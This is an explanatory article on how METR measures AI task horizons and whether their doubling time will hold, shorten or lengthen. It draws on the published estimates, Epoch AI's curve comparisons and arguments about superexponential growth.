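# Whether AI task-horizon doubling times will hold, shorten or lengthen

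## What a task horizon is, and what it means for its doubling time to change

An AI system's task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes with a stated probability. A system with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human an hour. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and calls it the "time horizon". Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the 50% horizon of the best language models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later measurements have given doubling times closer to four months, and researchers disagree about whether the pace will hold, quicken or slow. Because the growth is exponential, a modest change in the doubling time shifts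 by years the date when AI systems could take on projects that occupy a person for months.

The task horizon addresses a practical problem with ordinary benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions developers use to compare models. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, who co-wrote the paper, explains that a benchmark usually covers one field or one level of difficulty. Once models score near the maximum, researchers have to move to a harder benchmark and compare the two by eye. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts a three-second question and an eight-hour project on the same scale.

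Rein and his colleagues ranked tasks by duration rather than by how few people can do them, because models were already solving Olympiad mathematics problems that defeat nearly everyone while failing at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the paper, attributes these failures more to AI agents' difficulty in stringing together long sequences of actions than to a lack of the knowledge any single step required. Duration is a rough proxy for the number of steps. Rein concedes that the underlying idea is still "mushy".

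### How METR measures a horizon

METR first times people. The 2025 paper used 170 tasks from three collections:

- 66 "software atomic actions" of 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files probably contains a password (GPT-2, from 2019, could do this one);
- 97 tasks from a collection called HCAST, from one minute to about 30 hours, in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning;
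- 7 machine-learning research tasks from a collection called RE-Bench, which METR set at eight hours each.

Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a person about a minute. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples alone, takes 56 minutes, and rewriting a trading simulator to run on graphics chips takes eight hours.

The people attempting the longer tasks were professionals with about five years' experience on average. For HCAST tasks, METR paid them bonuses for finishing and for finishing quickly. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. This keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. The calculation leaves out failed attempts, and METR's researchers had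 to estimate the times for 21 HCAST tasks themselves.

Next, METR runs the model on the same tasks inside a "scaffold", software that gives it tools such as a command line. The 2025 paper used about eight runs per task. METR now uses six, according to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program scores each run, and METR converts the score to success or failure. Where scores are continuous, METR sets the pass mark at human performance, so a model that completes most of a hard research task still fails.

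The last step is to fit a curve. For each model, Kwa and colleagues assume that the probability of success depends on the logarithm of human time:

p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit estimates h and β for each model, where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

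Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Together these imply a β close to 1 (with natural logarithms), and at β = 1 the odds of success are h/t. The fitted curve gives this model about a one-in-three chance of success on a two-hour task and one in five on a four-hour task.

A model's actual success rates don't fall as smoothly with task length as the fitted curve does. *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, and on none at tasks of two to four hours. The fitted curve smooths over this drop and puts the model's horizon at 59 minutes. The post's broader criticism is that people were drawing large conclusions about AI timelines from just 14 tasks.

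The fit also needs tasks that the model fails. When these ran short, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). That interval spans almost four doublings. METR has since warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on TH1.1, the task suite it adopted in January 2026.

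### Reading the number

A 16-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an AI system works on it. METR notes that agents typically finish several times faster than people do, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one 1,000-hour task, because many people or copies of a model could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault and understanding that fault requires remembering what has already been tried.

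When a model succeeds "half the time" on tasks of a given length, there are some it always completes, some it always fails, and some where its results vary between attempts. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

"Human time" means the time a task takes a competent newcomer. METR's testers know the field but have never seen the project before. To check how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues timed people on a few issues from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. Measured against the maintainers, the same models would have had much shorter horizons. The horizons also come from tasks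 in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields, METR has found similar exponential trends but quite different absolute levels.

### From a straight line to a doubling time

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling covers the same vertical distance, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals therefore forms a straight line. If log₂ h = a + bt, where h is the horizon and t is now the date, the horizon doubles each time t grows by 1/b. The doubling time is therefore 1/b, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

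Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line to 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025 and found a doubling time of 212 days (95% confidence interval 171 to 249 days). At that rate, horizons grow about 3.3-fold a year (range 2.8 to 4.4). The 80% horizons are much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days. By extending the line, they projected a 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. They also noted that models from 2024 onwards seemed to be above the line, though the gap was hard to tell from noise.

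The slope is much better established than any single point on the line. If METR's human times were all three times too long, every horizon would be three times too long, and correcting them would lower the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. An error as large as the typical spread between individual people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR (2026) got a similar result when it enlarged its task suite in January. It combined new estimates for models since 2023 with the old ones for earlier models, and the doubling time over the full series was 196 days, the same as before.

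Errors that grow or shrink along the scale are more serious, because they change the slope of the trend line. Kwa and colleagues found one when they repeated the exercise on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with estimated completion times. The estimates were too short, especially for the easiest issues, which lowered the weaker models' horizons and made progress look faster. The doubling time came out at around 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have had stronger people attempting the harder tasks, which would be a bias of the same type, but this can't be checked from the published data. The fitting method can also change the slope. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. A 20% cut is about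 a third of one doubling, so this error shifts the trend by weeks.

### When the doubling time itself changes

When a task horizon grows exponentially, its doubling time is constant and its trend is a straight line on a log scale. A bend in that line can be described by r, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. If r is 1, the trend holds. If r is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, which is called superexponential growth. If r is above 1, each doubling takes longer, so growth slows even though the horizon keeps rising.

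If the first doubling takes T months, the second takes rT, the third r²T, and so on. The total for n doublings is

T + rT + r²T + … + rⁿ⁻¹T = T(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

or simply nT when r = 1. Suppose the horizon starts at 16 hours and the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, to about 16,400 hours, or roughly eight working years.

| r | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
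|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5 months | about 26 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.1 | 9.4 months | about 64 months |

The two outer cases differ by more than three years, even though a 10% change per doubling in either direction would be hard to notice from one model to the next. If r is below 1, the total time can never exceed T/(1 − r), however many doublings it includes. At r = 0.9 that limit is 40 months, which is how long steady growth takes to complete ten doublings, and under the formula the horizon would pass every finite length in that time. A constant r below 1 is therefore a strong assumption, and no one should expect a real quantity to follow the formula that far.

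The historical data rule out only large changes in the doubling time. METR compared three curves on the models from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A straight line corresponds to r = 2, because each doubling covers twice the distance of the last at the same speed, and a simple hyperbola corresponds to r = ½. The comparison is therefore evidence against these two extremes, but it tells us much less about values such as 0.9 or 1.1, which are the ones in dispute.

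Over shorter distances, the present doubling time matters far more than r. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, or about 24 months at the original seven months each. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, was published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the update's doubling time as 3.6 months, which would shorten the 24 months to 12. By contrast, if the first doubling takes four months, moving r from 0.9 to 1.1 changes the arrival date only from about 12 months to 15. Measurement error can easily hide a three-month gap, so the next year or so of data may show how fast horizons are growing now without showing whether the growth is speeding up.

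### What could bend the line

Arguments about r depend on the compute and methods used to build and run models. Training compute is the computation developers use to train a model, experimental compute is what they use for research experiments, and inference compute is what it takes to run the finished model. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute.

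In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Developers use RL to make reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer; OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. RL suits verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes programming and mathematics as natural targets for this reason. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, cites choosing a new research direction as work where RL is harder to apply, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. METR built its original suite from tasks that a program can score, so the historical trend describes progress on the kind of work RL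 suits best. The November update added more open-ended tasks.

Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay sceptical of horizon forecasts, Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Forecasters use the rule to estimate horizons for models that METR has not measured.

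Four arguments about the future of the trend draw on these ideas:

- Each doubling gets easier, because a system that can already plan and correct itself over long tasks has less left to learn; this puts r below 1.
- Longer tasks need new kinds of skill, which success on shorter tasks neither teaches nor tests; this puts r above 1.
- The recent pace depends on rapid growth in compute and RL, so r will rise above 1 when that growth slows.
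- AI systems now speed up AI research itself, an effect that METR examined inside one developer in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026); if it strengthens as models improve, it pushes r below 1.

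## The shift from seven-month to four-month doubling

Measurements since 2025 consistently show task horizons growing faster than Kwa and colleagues first found, but it is unclear what kind of change this is. Reasoning models may have caused a one-off jump, after which horizons go back to doubling every seven months. They may have started a new trend with a shorter but constant doubling time. Or the doubling time may still be shrinking, in which case any figure published now will soon be too long.

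### The published figures

The doubling time depends heavily on which models go into the fit. When METR introduced TH1.1 in January 2026, it gave figures for three starting years, and each later start produced a shorter doubling time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, made an estimate from METR's 80% horizons in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Faisal gives the newest figure, for the November update in which Kinniment and colleagues combined TH1.1 with TH2, a suite that adds much longer tasks.

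| Estimate | Models and horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| TH1.1, January 2026 | models since 2019, 50% horizon | 196 days (6.5 months) |
| TH1.1, January 2026 | models since 2023, 50% horizon | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| TH1.1, January 2026 | models since 2024, 50% horizon | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| AISI, May 2026 | METR's 80% horizons | 4.2 months |
| TH1.1 and TH2, November 2026 | frontier models | 3.6 months |

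The 3.6-month doubling time may not be a further speed-up, although it looks like one in news reports that compare it with an earlier figure of four months. It equals about 110 days, which is shorter than the 131 days for models since 2023 but within the confidence interval of 107 to 161 days that METR gave for that fit. It is longer than the 89 days for models since 2024. Growth could therefore have sped up or slowed down since January, depending on the starting year used for the comparison.

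AISI's figure is also weaker confirmation than it seems. METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent estimates. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) points out that if a model gets better at tasks it rarely completes, the fitted curve flattens and the model's 80% horizon can fall.

Some of the shortening comes from a change in the tasks. To make its new suite, TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions then fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Because earlier models' horizons fell and later models' rose, the trend became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. But the speed-up also appears on the original suite, where the doubling time was 165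 days for models since 2023 and 109 days, far below seven months, for models since 2024.

### What each reading predicts for 2027

A one-off jump can shorten a fitted doubling time even if the underlying pace stays the same. Suppose horizons double every seven months, but reasoning models add one extra doubling at once. A line fitted across the jump will be too steep because it spreads the extra doubling over the whole period. For evenly spaced models, a jump of J doublings in the middle of a period of L years adds 1.5J/L doublings a year to the slope. Over two years, one extra doubling adds 0.75 to the usual 1.7 a year, which reduces the fitted doubling time from seven months to 4.9. Over the full series since 2019, the same jump would reduce it only to about 6.5 months.

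METR's January figures show this pattern, with doubling times dropping a lot in the short fits and hardly at all in the long one. A lasting change of pace in 2024 would also produce it, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which interpretation is right.

They differ much more in what they imply for the next year. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Taking that as a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, the forecasts are:

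| Reading | Doubling time over the next year | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | back to 7 months | about 130 hours |
| New steady slope | 3.6 months throughout | about 400 hours |
| Continuing acceleration (r = 0.9) | falls from 3.6 to 2.4 months | about 580 hours |

If the speedup was a one-time jump and the old pace has returned, the horizon would be about 130 hours in late 2027, just short of a working month (167 hours). With steady growth it would be about 400 hours, or two and a half working months, and with continuing acceleration about three and a half months. A year of data should show whether the old pace has returned, because the first two forecasts are 1.6 doublings apart. The forecasts for steady growth and acceleration differ by only half a doubling, which is less than METR's uncertainty about a single recent model.

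### Evidence against a return to the old pace

Among reasoning models, horizons kept doubling faster than every seven months, the rate they should have returned to if the jump reading is right. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of about 40 minutes, according to Lee. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached 320 minutes on TH1.1. That is three doublings in under twelve months, or just under four months each. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and even at the bottom of that range the doubling time would be about five and a half months.

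The jump would also have to be implausibly large. By the formula above, cutting the doubling time from the full-series 196 days to 89 over a two-year period requires a sudden eightfold gain, or about three extra doublings. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen a reasonable case for something like this, in which developers would scale up RL and horizons might reach eight hours by that month. That did not happen, and he saw no very large jumps. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

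In early 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that if seven-month doubling continued from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours, the horizon would be somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours because the recent pace might be faster. The working-week horizon reported in November is about twice what the old trend implied. Some of that gap could come from TH2's new tasks, since the last change of task suite moved GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but a horizon above the old trend counts against a return to seven-month doubling.

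Someone who favours the jump reading could reply that there was a second jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi concedes that the public models alone allow this view but argues that it fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), citing METR's assessment, reports that with those models, progress on Anthropic's own index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). However, METR had to leave out most of its key evidence at Anthropic's request.

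Relying on a second jump has a more basic problem. If large jumps keep arriving every year or two, they are part of the trend, and a forecast based on the slower growth between them will be too low. Interpreting the shift as a jump implies a slowdown only if no comparable jump follows.

### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

The most systematic test so far is *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which Epoch AI published in April 2026. It covers four measures of capability:

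- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), extended back to a GPT-3.5 result from March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizons on TH1.1;
- a mathematics index built from several benchmarks, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together so that models can be compared even if they answered different questions;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools.

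Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, which assumes a constant pace. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, so that both the level and the slope could differ. A third was a line with at most one bend, placed wherever it best fit the data. The other five allowed smooth acceleration: a line with a slowly growing slope, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a fixed date. Because Epoch had already taken the logarithm of METR's horizons, an exponential on that measure means that the number of doublings grows exponentially.

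A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch tested the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, initially January 2024 for METR's horizons, and measured the prediction errors for later models. It then added the next observation and repeated the process, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. Before comparing the curves, Epoch chose the average error over the six months after each cutoff as its main score. The overall conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, which included counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases.

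Epoch found that progress on ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index had clearly sped up compared with a single trend line from 2023 onward. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best across the three measures. Reasoning models started above the trend for other models and then improved two to three times as fast, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to between 2.3 and 3.5 months. Extending Epoch's best fit into 2027 means steady growth at the faster rate.

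The two-line fit benefits somewhat from hindsight in this comparison, because it depends on knowing which models are reasoning models, and nobody could have predicted from the 2023 data that such models were coming. Using it as a forecast assumes that no similar change is coming. Epoch also warns that the split is untidy, because within a few months developers scaled up inference compute, used more RL and had models write out their reasoning. RL may be the main cause. OpenAI's measure of how well its models predict text barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi takes this as a sign that nearly all the gains came from later training and reasoning.

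WeirdML V2 was the exception, showing no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch suggests that recent RL training hasn't focused on work with so few attempts and no tools. If so, the speed-up is partly specific to how developers now train and run their models. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could be hard to detect.

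### Why steady growth and acceleration look alike

Two separate lines fit best overall, but on each measure several of the smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well. Epoch checked whether the ranking changed when it dropped one model at a time, or a tenth of the data in the versions with daily values. It counted a curve among the best if the curve beat the leader in at least 5% of these trials. Enough curves met this threshold that Epoch declined to give a precise growth rate.

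A sudden change in doubling time and a continuous acceleration can fit the same data almost equally well but give different forecasts. Suppose horizons double every seven months for a year and a half, then every four months for another year and a half. On a log scale, this is a line with one bend. A quadratic, which speeds up continuously, can stay within 9% of that line for all three years. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from roughly half the central estimate to double it, so a 9% difference is too small to detect. Six months after the data end, however, the quadratic gives a horizon about 1.5 times as long as the bent line does, and after a year about 2.3 times as long.

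More models would help, but only 11 of the models in TH1.1 set a record when they were released. Epoch mainly forecasts six months ahead, and at that distance the gap between the two curves is still smaller than the uncertainty about one model.

A few data points, such as Greenblatt's yearly figures, can easily suggest more acceleration than later data support. The doubling time fell from 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025, over roughly two doublings, so each doubling took about 0.86 times as long as the one before (r ≈ 0.86). Had that continued, the doubling time would have been about two months by November 2026, but the reported figure is 3.6 months. That figure averages over a longer period, so it can't rule out a faster pace at the end, but it doesn't support acceleration that strong.

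### Beyond METR's tasks

In July 2025, METR compared horizons on nine benchmarks and found a median doubling time of about four months, with a range from 2.5 to 17 months. The recent pace on METR's own tasks is therefore fairly typical, although progress in some fields is much slower. This suggests that the faster pace isn't a quirk of METR's suite. The comparison is weaker evidence that progress sped up in the fields it covered, because a field with a four-month doubling time in 2025 may have had the same doubling time all along.

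AISI first estimated that horizons on its cybersecurity tasks were doubling every eight months, and later revised this to 4.7 months. Newer models then scored above both trend lines. This is the best evidence from outside the AI companies that acceleration is continuing, though a one-time jump in the latest models would look the same at first. Cyber tasks also resemble METR's in an important way, since a program can usually check whether an attack worked.

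ECI looks steadier and is less limited by the ceiling of any one suite. On Epoch's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch's Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out in September 2026, scores 166. Scores therefore rose 20 points in the first 14 months and 16 in the next 13. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At that rate, the later rise equals one doubling every four months, close to AISI's 4.2. The scores show no sign that the pace picked up again after GPT-5. The single score hides differences between fields, though, as Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering.

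These results all come from benchmarks, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports figures for real research tasks inside the company. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Putting these numbers into METR's formula, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. This horizon is far shorter than the one on METR's suite, but it is growing at nearly the same rate.

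Naam, however, finds from OpenAI's data that horizons at 80% success on the company's internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The two results can both be right, because in the calculation above success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. The 80% horizon then barely moves, from about 13 minutes to 16. Those lengths are well outside the data's two-to-eight-hour range, so the exact values mean little, but they show how agents can improve quickly on hard tasks while remaining unreliable on easier ones. Newsroom America reports that models in METR's November tests still fell short of people on work that needs judgment, where progress may be slower still.

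### How far measurement limits the answer

TH1.1 has too few difficult tasks to measure the newest models precisely. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20. Those two figures are 1.3 doublings apart, or nearly five months of progress at the current pace. The newest model also strongly affects the slope of a fitted line because it is the last point. With eight models spread evenly over two years, raising the last one's estimate by 1.3 doublings shortens a four-month doubling time to about 3.5 months. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be a statistical artifact.

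The suite is also effectively smaller than its task count suggests. METR notes that its roughly 230 tasks come from about 80 families of similar tasks, so a model that can do one task in a family can often do several. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that TH1.1 is exhausted only at 50% success and has plenty of room left at 80%. This is a fair reason to check the 80% horizons, but they come from the same fitted curve, so poor information about the hardest tasks affects them too.

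Human times are least certain for the long tasks that matter most now. METR timed people on only five of the 31 TH1.1 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If those estimates were twice as long as the true times while the shorter timings were accurate, recent horizons could be overstated by up to a factor of two. TH2 extends the range, but timing people on very long tasks is expensive. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, assuming it could find programmers willing to take a month off to do it.

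Ordinary errors in human completion times distort the trend less. The shift in doubling time in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis was under 10%, which is too small to explain the drop from seven months to four, though it is about as large as the difference between four months and 3.6.

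## The argument that each doubling gets easier

Horizons might keep speeding up because of what long tasks are like, whatever developers spend. On this view, once an AI system can work on a problem for weeks, learning to work on it for months takes less improvement than the step from minutes to hours did. That would put r below 1 and make growth superexponential. The argument has three premises:

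- A system that matches skilled people at tasks of every length has no upper limit on its horizon. If AI gets there by some definite date, horizons must outgrow any exponential on the way.
- Long tasks differ less from each other than short ones do. Someone who can run a one-year project needs few new skills to run a two-year one, while going from one minute to two may need several.
- Planning, keeping track of progress and catching one's own mistakes are general skills. Once a system has learned them, they serve for every longer task.

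This argument does not depend on AI systems speeding up AI research. Such a speedup would shorten the doubling time even if every doubling were equally hard, and forecasters usually add it separately.

### Why a constant r below 1 gives a finite date

If each doubling takes a constant fraction r of the time the previous one took, with r below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into T/(1 − r) months, where T is the length of the first in months. If the first doubling takes four months, the limit is 40 months at r = 0.9 and 80 months at r = 0.95.

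Solving for the horizon after t months gives

h(t) = h₀(1 − t/t\*)^(−k), with t\* = T/(1 − r) and k = ln 2 / ln(1/r)

Here h₀ is the starting horizon and t\* is the date when the horizon becomes infinite. At r = 0.9, k is about 6.6, so the horizon grows roughly 96-fold whenever the time left until t\* halves.

The limit date t\* depends on how fast AI is improving but not on how capable it is today, because the starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula. Two systems with the same T and r become infinitely capable on the same day even if one begins at one second and the other at one week, which is an odd thing to believe about real systems.

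The limit is also extremely sensitive to r. The table starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a first doubling that takes four months, and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| r | Months to one working year | Months to 1,000 working years | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 16 | 25 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 32 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 44 | 80 |
| 0.98 | 22 | 54 | 200 |
| 1 | 23 | 62 | never |

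Raising r from 0.95 to 0.96 postpones the infinite horizon by 20 months but the one-year horizon by only about two weeks. METR could therefore never use measurements on tasks of up to a year to determine when the horizon would become infinite, even if it could make those measurements very precise.

### Does matching people mean having no limit?

In its January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR grants that there is a good argument that horizon growth must eventually become superexponential, because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can, would have an infinite horizon.

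The premise is less secure under METR's own definition. METR scores a model on how often it succeeds, without comparing its success rate to people's. People fail long tasks more often than short ones, so a system as good as people could drop below 50% at some length and have a finite horizon. An infinite 50% horizon requires the success rate to stay above 50% however long the task gets. METR's fitted curve can't represent this, because for any positive β the predicted success rate falls towards zero as tasks lengthen. The premise works better for another measure, the longest task at which the AI does as well as a person.

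AI also may not need an infinite time horizon to match people. A 40-year career is about 80,000 working hours, which is 2,000 times a working week, or 11 doublings. If each doubling took a steady 3.6 months, horizons would grow from a week to a career in about 40 months, by early 2030. METR measures serial labour, so a project that takes thousands of people a decade doesn't automatically count as a longer task than a career. A forecaster who only needs AI to match what one person can do in a lifetime can therefore assume a constant doubling time.

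METR warns that horizons of months or years are hard to interpret. All its tasks at the time were self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. An AI system with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. METR had no tasks with repeated human interaction that could distinguish these two cases, and different sensible ways of extending its task suite could produce quite different trends.

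Even if the premise is right, it implies only that the trend accelerates at some point, without specifying where. If horizons double every four months until they reach a working year and only then start accelerating at r = 0.9, the infinite horizon arrives after about 63 months rather than 40. For the first 23 of those months, the data would look exactly like a steady exponential. The argument needs its other two premises to show that acceleration will matter soon.

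### Do longer tasks differ less in difficulty?

The best-known statement of this premise comes from the research behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far surpass people. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) wrote that, for people, the gap in difficulty between one-month and two-month tasks seems smaller than that between one-day and two-day tasks. They added that this might not hold for AI systems, which had so far solved tasks more through knowledge than through general reasoning.

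They quantified the intuition by assuming that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Going from one working month to two then takes 63% as long as going from one day to two, and less than half as long as going from one hour to two. Going from one year to two takes about a sixth as long as going from one minute to two. These are strong claims about tasks that nobody has tested AI systems on. It is also reasonable to think that each doubling gets harder. An amateur can often get through a week's programming job by following tutorials, but few people would trust an amateur with a year-long project, and there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects to learn from.

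For shorter tasks, there is now some direct evidence. METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI systems rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so each doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In their simpler model, the log-odds that system j succeeds at a task of length t are

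α_j − β f(log₂ t)

where α_j is the system's overall ability and f converts human time into difficulty. The function f is a spline, a flexible curve built from joined pieces, which they only required never to fall. All 26 systems share it, so its shape describes the tasks and not any one system.

A second, more detailed model also lets each task's difficulty differ from what its length predicts, and lets tasks in the same family be harder or easier together. It accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to agree. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of runs by one system on one task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

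Nguyen and Fithian tested both models by splitting the 79 task families into five groups, predicting each group from a fit to the other four, and scoring the predictions in 12 ways. Both models did better than the straight-line version on all 12 scores, but most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference was too small to be sure of.

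Their curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to a straight line everywhere else. So a system that could do a 3-minute task was close to doing a 30-minute one, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, took much more improvement.

This is the most direct test so far of whether doublings get easier, and it doesn't support a steady decline in difficulty. The curve levels off in the middle and then gets steep again, whereas it would level off as tasks got longer if each doubling added less difficulty than the last. Above 30 minutes, each doubling has added about the same amount of difficulty.

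However, the evidence for the curve is weakest at its long end, because the suite stops at about 30 hours and METR estimated most of the human times for its longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect new tasks longer than a day to continue the straight line. They draw a hypothetical future in which the curve has more flat and steep stretches. A flat stretch between a week and a month would make horizons rise sharply, and a steep one would stall them.

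### What the flat stretch means for the 2023 to 2024 speed-up

The time a doubling takes depends on two things:

doubling time = difficulty added by the doubling / ability gained per month

Horizon growth can speed up because the next tasks are barely harder or because ability is growing faster. In 2023 and 2024, the best systems crossed the range of task lengths where difficulty rises little. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, and o1 had one of about 40 minutes in December 2024. A system in this range could gain several doublings from a small improvement, so fast growth there is weak evidence about whether later doublings will also be easy.

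The flat stretch isn't the main reason METR's published horizons have grown faster since 2024. METR's method fits a straight line through that stretch, which smooths over the easy doublings. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's horizons, once rescaled, match their own estimates of each system's overall ability almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The horizons from the flexible curve match those estimates less well. METR's chart is therefore effectively a chart of ability, labelled in minutes, and its steeper line after 2024 means that ability on this scale is growing faster.

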